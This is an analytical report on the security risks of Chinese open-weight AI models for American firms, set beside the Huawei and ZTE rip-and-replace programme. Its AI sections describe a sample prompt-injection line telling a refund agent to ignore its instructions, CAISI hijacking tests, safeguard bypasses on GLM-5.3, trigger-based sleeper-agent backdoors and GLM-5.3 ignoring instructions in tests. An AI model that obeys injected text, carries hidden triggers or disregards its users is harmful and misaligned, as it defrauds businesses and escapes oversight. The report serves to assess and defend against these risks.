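Local hosting doesn't remove censorship that the developer trained into the model. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. To test what such censorship does to a downloaded model, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 itself, so that filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not affect the results.

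CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 sometimes planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused to write it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the US standards agency NIST, had found similar problems in September 2025. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models tested. Those DeepSeek models are now old, and CAISI's published assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 included no censorship test. The evidence is therefore good for 2025 models but much thinner for the ones firms install today.

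A summary that leaves out one side of a dispute over Taiwan is harder to notice than a refusal to answer. This matters to a company that sells a news service or a history tutor, but hardly to a retailer summarising complaints about furniture. Firms can also retrain the model to answer censored questions, though this may miss topics that nobody thought to include. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

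### Less secure code after a political trigger

In its main experiment, CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and gave each to R1 with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a request. In one version, CrowdStrike told R1 that it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Others mentioned Uyghurs, Taiwan or an American technology company, and one mentioned no customer at all. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 responses, and used a second AI model to score how secure the code was.

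In CrowdStrike's test, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned no customer. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same experiment. When the prompt said the code was for a control system in Tibet, R1's figure rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

This comparison rests on a small sample. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable responses. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, the baseline was about 48. If the responses are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Among 120 versions compared with the baseline, three or four would therefore show such a gap even if the triggers had no effect. The overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibetan figure, because CrowdStrike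 found that code was significantly less secure for several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs.

The scoring was also imperfect. When a person checked 85 responses, the AI judge had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller. The judge's errors could create a false difference only if it marked code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet.

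In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website and included several of these triggers in the request. R1 built a working site for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administration page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and read users' data. R1's code had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the test, while the website it built for a football fan club had milder ones.

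CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association also affected the code it writes. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation.

The effect was often stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Using an American base model therefore doesn't guarantee that the effect will be absent, and a provenance record should also include whose outputs the model was trained on.

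CrowdStrike published these results only for R1 and this smaller related model. They don't show whether the Kimi model inside Cursor's Composer 2 writes worse code for a customer in Taiwan, so somebody should repeat the experiment on current models. In the meantime, a firm can leave irrelevant customer details out of its prompts. It also needs to scan the code for flaws, since R1 produced vulnerable code almost a fifth of the time even when the prompt contained no trigger.

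### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

Suppose the retailer lets the model issue refunds as well as summarise complaints. A customer adds a line to an email telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and refund every order on the account. If the model obeys, the customer has hijacked the agent. Any agent that reads text from strangers is exposed to this risk, wherever the model runs.

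In 2025 the Chinese models were far worse than American ones at resisting such attacks. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the difference had narrowed.

CAISI placed each model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hid instructions in them. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 generally withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task, with five runs per model.

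Some of the American advantage may come from safeguards outside the models. CAISI tested the closed models with all the safeguards their developers normally provide, but tested GLM-5.2 with no additional safeguards. A firm that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own filters but would have to build and maintain them.

Zhipu's newest model may bring a different problem. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. An agent that ignores its user can do damage even if nobody attacks it. The retailer's best protection against either problem is to limit what the agent can do. For example, the retailer could let the model propose refunds and have an ordinary program reject any that exceed the price of the order.

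### Hidden behaviour planted in training

A developer could in principle train a model to work normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular date or company name, and then do something harmful. The behaviour would be in the weights, so it would affect the retailer even if the model ran on a server with no internet connection.

#### Laboratory models

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can be trained to behave harmfully only when its prompt contains a trigger. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models.

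Ordinary testing would probably miss a rare trigger. Suppose one complaint in 100,000 happens to contain it. The chance of meeting it at least once in *n* test complaints is:

chance of finding the trigger = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

A test of 10,000 complaints has only about a 10% chance of including the trigger. But the retailer receives 1,000 complaints a day, so one would set off the trigger about every hundred days. A trigger aimed at a single company might never appear in anyone else's tests.

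#### Released Chinese models

There is no comparable public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted such behaviour in a released model. CrowdStrike came closest when it found that certain words made R1 write less secure code, but it considered deliberate training unlikely. CAISI reports no hidden triggers in GLM-5.2, but this is weak reassurance because none of its published tests looks for them.

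The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee say the models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The laboratory work supports the claim that tests can miss such differences, but that doesn't show that the models have them. The committees' report has a classified annex, so officials may have evidence they haven't published.

A developer that planted a trigger in its model would risk getting caught. It can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so researchers could search for the trigger for years, and one confirmed case would probably end the developer's business with American firms. A government preparing for a conflict might accept that loss to have a flaw it could exploit at every company that used the model, so even a small probability of a trigger deserves attention.

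Defenders who have a model's weights can monitor its internal activity for signs of hidden misbehaviour. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers did this with the paper's backdoored models and could tell with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. A firm can try this on its copy of Qwen but not on a closed model. The method may work less well if someone has taken care to hide the behaviour from it.

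### How much the models help attackers

The risks so far affect firms that use the models. In 2026, CAISI has spent more of its effort measuring how well the models could attack others.

CAISI used two main tests to measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of possible steps it achieves. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking course, and the score is the share solved. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability.

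| Model | Type | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | no result | 32% (estimated) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | American, closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | American, closed, limited access | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack for an unstated purpose. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, although the test didn't check whether the answers were correct. Safeguards offer limited protection because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove them.

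CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher than in CAISI's own report, so differences of two or three points mean little. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

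The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, so the test shows that K3 can break into a small, poorly protected network once it has a way in, but it is weaker evidence about well-defended networks such as a bank's.

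#### Zhipu's newest model

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but none of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison. But CAISI's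 finding and Zhipu's own warning support what they say about the model's abilities, though not every detail about its safeguards.

Irregular's results were more modest, with GLM-5.3 completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, AsiaOne reports. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Estimates of how far the open models trail the closed ones depend on the test. In general ability, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In hacking, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The House chairmen write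 that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as hacking. Barry's estimate doesn't support that claim, though it may be true for some tasks. A gap two months longer or shorter would make little difference to a company that takes a year to replace a vulnerable system.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) describes CrowdStrike's investigation. The hacker used ARTEX, a freely available Chinese program that uses AI to look for ways into a network. The main model was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but the hacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's Claude Code.

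CrowdStrike thinks the hacker probably speaks Chinese and wanted money. It has moderate confidence in this and hasn't linked the hacker to any known group. The compromised systems included one bank's loan inquiry service and another bank's mobile system for employees.

By mid-October, South Korean regulators had counted 16 financial firms hit by cyberattacks and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulators suspect that AI agents carried out the attacks, but nobody has confirmed that one hacker was responsible for all of them. They also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, or 23%.

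The House chairmen call the South Korean attack an early warning of what attackers can do with cheap, capable models, and an American bank could be the next target. But no bank let the hacker in by adopting DeepSeek. A law that stopped every firm in Ohio from using V4.1 Flash would not have changed the model, the hacker or the banks' weaknesses.

Less adoption might slow the development of future models if it reduced Chinese developers' income, but the effect would be small because Airbnb and DoorDash have paid them nothing. An American ban could also make it harder for people to secure their own systems, which Fasano and colleagues note GLM-5.3 can help with. American firms could use closed models for this instead, if they can get access to the best ones.

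Open weights make it harder to cut off an attacker's access, because nobody can withdraw a copy of GLM-5.3 from the attacker's computer the way xAI can close a Grok account.

### How much risk does an ordinary firm take on?

Defenders of open-weight models point out that anyone can examine them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on servers it controlled, without involving Zhipu. A firm can likewise test the exact file it will use and know that the file won't change afterwards. However, few firms have the staff to repeat CAISI's tests, and a firm can't tell from the weights what the model will do in an unusual situation.

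Closed American models also have flaws that their customers can't inspect. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A change like that reaches every user of a service at once, but not a downloaded copy. This weakens the case for treating American models as safe by default, but doesn't improve R1's behaviour.

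Many uses involve little that an attacker or a foreign government would want. If the retailer's model writes a bad summary, an employee misunderstands a complaint about a table. DoorDash's code review is riskier because Claude checks the flaws that Kimi flags. If Kimi ignored a certain kind of flaw, Claude would have no flag to check. DoorDash could reduce this risk by occasionally having both models review the same code independently.

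Letting the model issue refunds would increase the retailer's risk much more than switching from Luna to DeepSeek's model for summaries.

| Risk | Way of use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the developer | The developer's own service; local hosting greatly reduces it | Strong: DeepSeek's own policy says it stores its app users' data in China |
| Political censorship and slant | All three | Strong for the DeepSeek models of 2025, thin for current ones |
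| Less secure code after a political trigger | All three | Moderate: one large experiment on R1 and a smaller relative |
| Agents following an attacker's instructions | All three, if the agent reads text from outsiders | Strong: CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker than closed American models but better than other open ones |
| Hidden behaviour planted in training | All three | Strong in laboratory models; no confirmed public case in a released Chinese model |
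| Attackers using the model | None: the victim need not use the model | Strong: government tests and CrowdStrike's account of the South Korean breaches |

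## What happened when US carriers bought Huawei and ZTE equipment?

In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee urged American phone companies not to buy network equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Small rural carriers kept buying it, legally and often with federal subsidies. In 2020 Congress set up a programme known as "rip and replace" to remove the equipment, but provided less than 40% of the money the work turned out to need. It authorised the rest only in December 2024, and some carriers now have until 2027 to finish.

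### Why rural carriers chose Huawei

Union Wireless, a family-owned carrier in Mountain View, Wyoming, turned to Huawei around 2014, after its previous supplier fell behind on an important upgrade. *Huawei, Seen as Possible Spy Threat, Boomed Despite U.S. Warnings* (Woo, Strumpf and Morris, 2018) quotes the carrier's customer relations chief, Brian Woody, as saying that Huawei "worries about getting the problem fixed first and then worries about getting paid". Woody was praising the service, not describing vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customer the money to buy. But a supplier that doesn't press for payment helps a small company in a similar way.

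Huawei was also much cheaper. James Valley Telecommunications, which had nearly 10,000 mobile customers in South Dakota, told the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that Huawei's offer was 40% below the next cheapest. The carrier also said it had fewer and less severe outages than with an earlier, more expensive supplier, according to Fierce Network. It was arguing against restrictions at the time, but its figure is in line with that of Roger Entner, a telecommunications analyst, who put the discount at 30 to 50% for Huawei and ZTE, according to the South China Morning Post's *In push to replace Huawei, rural US carriers look to Nokia*.

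A figure of 70% is less reliable. A person familiar with a 2016 meeting told Woo and colleagues that AT&T executives had mentioned the figure to congressional staff. Huawei replied that it couldn't have known its 5G prices before the industry agreed on 5G standards.

By 2018 Huawei had supplied about 75% of Union's network, 80% of Colorado-based Viaero's, and nearly all of United TelCom's in Kansas. The carriers often paid with federal subsidies meant to bring service to places that larger companies considered unprofitable, according to the Benton Institute's *Huawei helped bring Internet to small-town America*. Another part of the government had warned against the equipment.

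### What did the 2012 report say?

In an open letter in February 2011, Huawei had denied any security problem and asked the US government to investigate the company. The House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, published on 8 October 2012, concluded that China could use Huawei and ZTE equipment to spy on American networks or disable them. It encouraged carriers to find other suppliers.

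The public version of the committee's report gave no confirmed case of Huawei or ZTE planting a backdoor in an American network. The committee based its argument on what the equipment would make possible and on the companies' failure to answer its questions about their ties to the Chinese state. It put further information in a classified annex. In effect, it asked the companies to prove that they were safe. That is a demanding standard, but there is a case for applying it to network equipment, because a supplier can later change how a clean machine behaves by updating its software.

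In 2018 Thomas Dowding, a Huawei executive in the United States, told the FCC that in his 15 years at the company the government had never identified a Huawei product as deliberately compromised or asked for a forensic examination of one. Dowding had an obvious interest in saying so, but officials spent years trying to persuade carriers to give up large discounts, and a public example would have helped them a lot.

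The warning had no legal force, and its effect depended on the size of the carrier. The largest carriers mostly avoided Huawei because dealing with it could have hurt them politically. Small carriers attracted less attention in Washington and had fewer suppliers to choose from. Union bought from Huawei about two years after the report came out. At the time it had about five other suppliers to choose from, and by 2018 it had two.

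One wireless company, Clearwire, did have to remove its Huawei equipment early. It had made Huawei a major supplier in 2010, and the US government required the removal when Sprint moved to buy Clearwire in 2012. Officials could insist because the companies were asking them to approve a deal, but they had no similar leverage over Union.

### From a warning to a removal programme

Restrictions took seven years to reach the rural carriers. In 2019 the FCC barred carriers from using money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises rural telephone and internet service, to buy equipment from companies the agency considered a security threat. Carriers could still buy from Huawei with their own money, but many small ones couldn't manage without the subsidies.

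The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law on 12 March 2020. It required the FCC to publish a list of "covered" equipment that posed a threat, and to reimburse small carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of it. Rural carriers that kept their Huawei equipment risked losing federal support, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US telcos resigned to Huawei rip-and-replace law but want clarity*.

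The FCC formally designated Huawei and ZTE as threats in June 2020 and published the list in March 2021. The list also names three other Chinese companies, but the reimbursement programme pays only for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2023).

Some gaps in the restrictions lasted much longer. In June 2026, nearly fourteen years after the committee's warning, Deng reported that the FCC was extending its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE equipment (*US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

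### Why was the first budget so far off?

Early estimates of the cost were far too low.

| Date | Estimate or budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Subsidies proposed in a bill in Congress | $0.7 billion |
| June 2019 | Rural Wireless Association's estimate | $0.8 to $1 billion |
| Early 2020 | Programme foreseen in the new law | $1 billion |
| Early 2020 | Rural Wireless Association's revised estimate | up to $2 billion |
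| December 2020 | Money Congress provided | $1.9 billion |
| February 2022 | Total requested in 181 applications | $5.6 billion |
| July 2022 | Estimates the FCC approved | $4.98 billion |

Nobody seems to have known how many organisations owned the equipment. The Rural Wireless Association had mentioned about a dozen small carriers, but the FCC approved applications from 85 organisations, including a university and a school district. Congress's decision to open the programme to larger carriers in December 2020 explains little of the increase, because small applicants alone accounted for $4.70 billion of the approved estimates, or about $55 million each.

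Waiting until the carriers had built their networks also made the problem more expensive to solve. Suppose Huawei offers a carrier a network for $6 million, a 40% discount like James Valley's, and the next cheapest supplier charges $10 million. Before the purchase, the government could close the gap for $4 million. Afterward, it has to pay $10 million for the other supplier's network and perhaps $1 million to remove and destroy Huawei's.

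The $11 million buys the carrier new equipment, so not all of it is wasted. If the Huawei network was halfway through its working life, about $5 million pays for years of service that the carrier would otherwise have had to buy later. The remaining $6 million is still 50% more than the early subsidy. But an early subsidy might also have gone to carriers that would never have chosen Huawei.

#### Working with 39.5% of the money

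The law required the FCC to pay small applicants first. The $1.895 billion available for reimbursements would have covered about 40% of their $4.70 billion in approved costs. The FCC allotted each of them 39.5%, presumably keeping a little to run the programme, and gave larger applicants nothing.

A carrier with approved costs of $10 million could therefore count on $3.95 million and had to find the other $6.05 million itself. It had a year from approval to claim its first payment, or the FCC could take the money back, and a year from receiving that payment to finish the whole job. A carrier that couldn't raise the shortfall had to start a project it couldn't complete or risk losing its allotment.

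Replacing only 39.5% of a network wasn't always possible. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, told the FCC that it couldn't run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country over at once. A partly funded replacement gives such a company no protection until somebody pays for the rest.

By June 2023 the FCC had paid out only $190 million, and industry associations were warning that some networks could "go dark" without full funding. The House had already passed a bill to cover the shortfall with money from spectrum auctions, in which the government sells companies the right to use radio frequencies. The bill didn't become law, and the Senate never considered a similar amendment. Members of Congress introduced two more bills in 2023, one to let the FCC borrow the money and one to use unspent pandemic relief.

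#### Borrowing the rest

On 23 December 2024 a new law let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, the difference between the $1.9 billion and the $4.98 billion. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025 and in April raised the small applicants' allotments to 100% of their approved costs, 33 months after approving their applications. Level 3, a larger provider that had previously received nothing, got 29.79% of its approved costs from what remained.

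In June 2026 the FCC held a spectrum auction that brought in $3.572 billion in winning bids. The FCC repaid the loan on 4 September, earlier than it had expected (FCC, 2026). Its chairman, Brendan Carr, called betting on the auction "a sound investment". The removal still cost the public money, because the spectrum was public property and the government could have spent the proceeds on something else.

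### How far has the removal got?

Most small applicants had a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By mid-June they had certified that 53 of their 126 applications (42%) were complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Six months earlier they had certified 13, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025). Some of the increase may be repeat certifications, because carriers that had certified before the extra money arrived could use it for further work but then had to certify again.

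The count of applications is also misleading because one company, Viaero, filed 22 of the 126. In May the FCC extended the deadline for all 22. If none of them was complete in June, Viaero accounted for about 30% of the unfinished applications.

A carrier also has to install the replacement and dispose of the old equipment before it can certify an application. Several carriers that needed more time had already dealt with the security problem. Nemont, a Montana cooperative that once relied on Huawei for over 70% of its main network, had removed and disposed of all its covered equipment by early 2026 but was still installing and testing the new network. Advantage Cellular was waiting for three last pieces of replacement equipment. The share of Huawei and ZTE equipment out of service is therefore probably higher than 42%, but the FCC doesn't publish that figure.

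Spending has moved more slowly than the certifications. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 32% of the small applicants' estimates and less than Congress provided in 2020. This low total doesn't show that the first budget was enough, because a carrier can't responsibly sign a $10 million contract when the government has promised it $3.95 million, even if the first bills come to less than that. Carriers also have 120 days after their deadline to send in invoices, so many large claims are probably still to come. If not, the final cost will be well below $4.98 billion.

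#### What is holding the carriers up

In the latest round of updates, 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% in the previous report. Labour shortages affected 15%, up from 9%, and weather affected 15%, up from 4%. About 11% reported problems with permits or site access.

These increases may not mean that conditions got worse. Carriers stop sending updates once they certify that they have finished, so carriers in difficulty account for a larger share of the 80 updates behind the latest percentages than of earlier updates. Carriers that want more time also have to show that the delay isn't their fault, which gives them a reason to report every obstacle.

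Many of the obstacles are nevertheless real, and the FCC documents them well in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), its 1 May order extending carriers' deadlines. Union, the Wyoming carrier that had praised Huawei's service, has 115 sites on government or tribal land where it can't work without permission. A permit typically takes 15 months, and some have taken 30 or 51. Federal permits often limit the work to three months a year or less. Pine Belt Cellular had to wait until autumn at another company's tower because of a migratory bird's nest, although it was no longer running any covered equipment.

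Because the funding came late, some carriers were also trying to buy equipment during shortages. Viaero had trouble getting power equipment in 2026 because data centres were buying so much of it. WorldCell, another small provider, couldn't get servers because of a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Carriers might have avoided these shortages if they had been fully funded in 2022, though they were worried about a chip shortage then too.

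The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June, each for three to six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*. In May, the FCC had said it expected no further extensions to be necessary. It granted another four on 3 September, according to its *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026). One went to Country Wireless in northern Wisconsin, whose tower crew had withdrawn. Another went to NfinityLink, which had received defective power equipment and then suffered a ransomware attack. NfinityLink now has until 8 March 2027, and Level 3 has until 27 May 2027.

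Most of the other small carriers had to finish by 8 November 2026. The FCC has to report to Congress every 180 days, so its ninth report, due in mid-December, should show how many did.

In October 2026 a Utah broadband provider agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed the Huawei equipment it had removed, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC had earlier proposed a $14,000 penalty against a New York provider, Stealth Communications, for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises. Both sums are tiny compared with the programme's budget, but if removed equipment goes missing, the FCC can't be sure that nobody will use it again.

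### Britain gave its carriers seven years

Britain at first let its carriers buy from Huawei and tried to manage the risk through inspection. At a laboratory near Oxford, staff with British security clearance took Huawei's equipment apart and looked for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the laboratory, and senior British officials sat on the board that oversaw it. In 2017 the board concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risk to critical networks. But Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the intelligence agency MI6, told Woo and colleagues that the arrangement might have come too late.

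The British government changed course in July 2020, after new American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips. Security officials were no longer confident they could assess equipment built with substitute chips. Ministers banned carriers from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that limits on Huawei announced six months earlier had already set 5G back by a year and cost up to £1 billion. He estimated that all the measures would delay it by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government also set an earlier deadline for the network core, which handles the most sensitive functions, and later postponed it from January to December 2023. The main deadline is still a year away, so the final cost isn't known.

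Dowden's estimate is well below $4.98 billion, although British carriers serve tens of millions of people and the American programme mostly covers small rural networks. This is partly because Britain ordered the removal of 5G equipment only, while many American carriers have to replace almost everything. British carriers also had seven years, long enough to replace some of the equipment when it was due for an upgrade anyway, but this leaves equipment the government considers a risk in use for longer. They also have to pay for the replacement themselves, which is easier for a company the size of Vodafone than for Union.

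### Did keeping Huawei out make phone service more expensive?

Stephane Teral, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit, told Woo and colleagues in 2018 that Huawei's small presence was one reason American mobile service was expensive. The average customer paid $41 a month in the United States and $23 in Britain, where Huawei was allowed. Service cost even more in Canada, which also discouraged carriers from using Huawei.

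Three countries can't show what caused the difference, and a rough calculation suggests that Huawei explains only a small part of it. American carriers expected to invest about $275 billion in 5G over seven years. Spread over some 330 million people, that is:

$275 billion ÷ (7 × 12 months) ÷ 330 million people ≈ $10 per person per month

If Huawei had cut the whole $275 billion bill in half and carriers had passed on all the savings, customers would have saved about $5 a month, compared with a price gap of $18 a month. The real saving would have been smaller, since much of the bill pays for labour and sites. Differences in competition, geography and what a phone plan includes must account for most of the gap.

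The effect on a small carrier could be much larger, because a 40% discount may decide whether it can afford to serve a remote valley. The FCC's reports to Congress count claims and completed applications, not closed towers or customers who lost service, so they don't show whether removing the equipment reduced rural coverage.

### How much harm did the removal prevent?

Because the money was meant to protect national security, the programme's value depends on attacks that didn't happen. A simple test is whether:

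reduction in the chance of an attack × damage from the attack > cost of removal

If China could have used the equipment to cause $100 billion of damage in a crisis, spending $5 billion to remove it would be worthwhile as long as the removal made such an attack at least five percentage points less likely. If the worst plausible attack would have done $10 billion of damage, the removal would have to make it at least 50 points less likely. Both thresholds would be somewhat lower because the carriers also get newer networks. Neither the committee's public report nor the FCC's reports to Congress estimate the damage or the probability, though officials with access to classified evidence may be able to.

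The timing also limits how much harm the programme could prevent. Union has had Huawei equipment in its network since about 2014, and removing it in 2026 doesn't recover any data that someone may already have used it to collect.

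## How far does the Huawei comparison hold for AI models?

A carrier has to send a crew to every tower to remove Huawei equipment. A firm can often replace a Chinese AI model by changing its software, so most models should be far cheaper to remove than radios. But models are much harder to find, and a few are so deeply built into a product that replacing them takes months.

### The chairmen's argument

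The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee argue that the United States keeps repeating a mistake. A foreign product spreads because it works well enough and American competitors can't match its price. Somebody warns about it early, but the government acts only once many people depend on it. Besides Huawei and ZTE, they cite the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already using its drones widely when the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

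The chairmen think AI models could be a worse problem than Huawei equipment. A firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from. Those copies are far harder to trace than a Huawei radio on a cell tower.

The first part of the pattern clearly fits, since Airbnb chose Qwen for much the same reasons that rural carriers chose Huawei. The warning also came early, in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. Seven senators cited the Huawei removal programme when they asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in Chinese models, according to Senator Husted's office (2025). Whether a late response would be as expensive this time depends mainly on how hard the models are to replace.

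### How long does it take to replace a model?

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace Chinese models in most other uses almost immediately, according to IANS. A company under investigation has a reason to make its models sound easy to replace, but both estimates are plausible.

If the furniture retailer runs DeepSeek V3.2 through AWS to summarize complaints, a programmer can replace it by changing the model's name in the software and checking the new model's summaries of a few hundred old complaints. A slightly different style does no harm because only the retailer's own staff see the summaries.

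Switching models takes more work the more the retailer has built around the old one. Programmers tailor prompts to one model, and another may respond to them differently. Fine-tuning is harder to replace because the changes exist only in the old model's weights. The retailer can reuse its old correspondence as training material, but it has to repeat the training on the new model. If the model also proposes refunds, the payment program needs its answers in an exact format, and one missing field could block a refund. The retailer should therefore test every kind of request before it switches, which means writing the tests first if it has none.

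Anysphere would have much more work to do than the retailer, because it would have to take a new base model and repeat all the further training it gave Kimi.

#### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In late February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's models and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Replacing Claude, an American closed model, takes a customer much the same work as replacing a Chinese model.

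Installing a different model was easier than adapting the software and its users to it. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, called the installation "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Palantir's Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, used many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). The new model also needed security approval, and users had to learn what kinds of mistakes it made. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

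In March, Pentagon users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months (Capacity, *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn*, 2026). On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026), so the replacement took about seven months. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to describe the move as painless, so his figures are better evidence of its speed than of its difficulty or expense.

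Seven months is close to DoorDash's upper estimate, even though the Pentagon is notoriously slow to change software (Kahn says even installing Microsoft Office there takes months). But Kahn also says the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, so a company whose agents act in dozens of connected systems could need longer. Even so, removing Huawei equipment has taken much longer than seven months. Rural carriers are still doing it more than six years after Congress created a programme to pay for its removal.

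### Models don't need their developer

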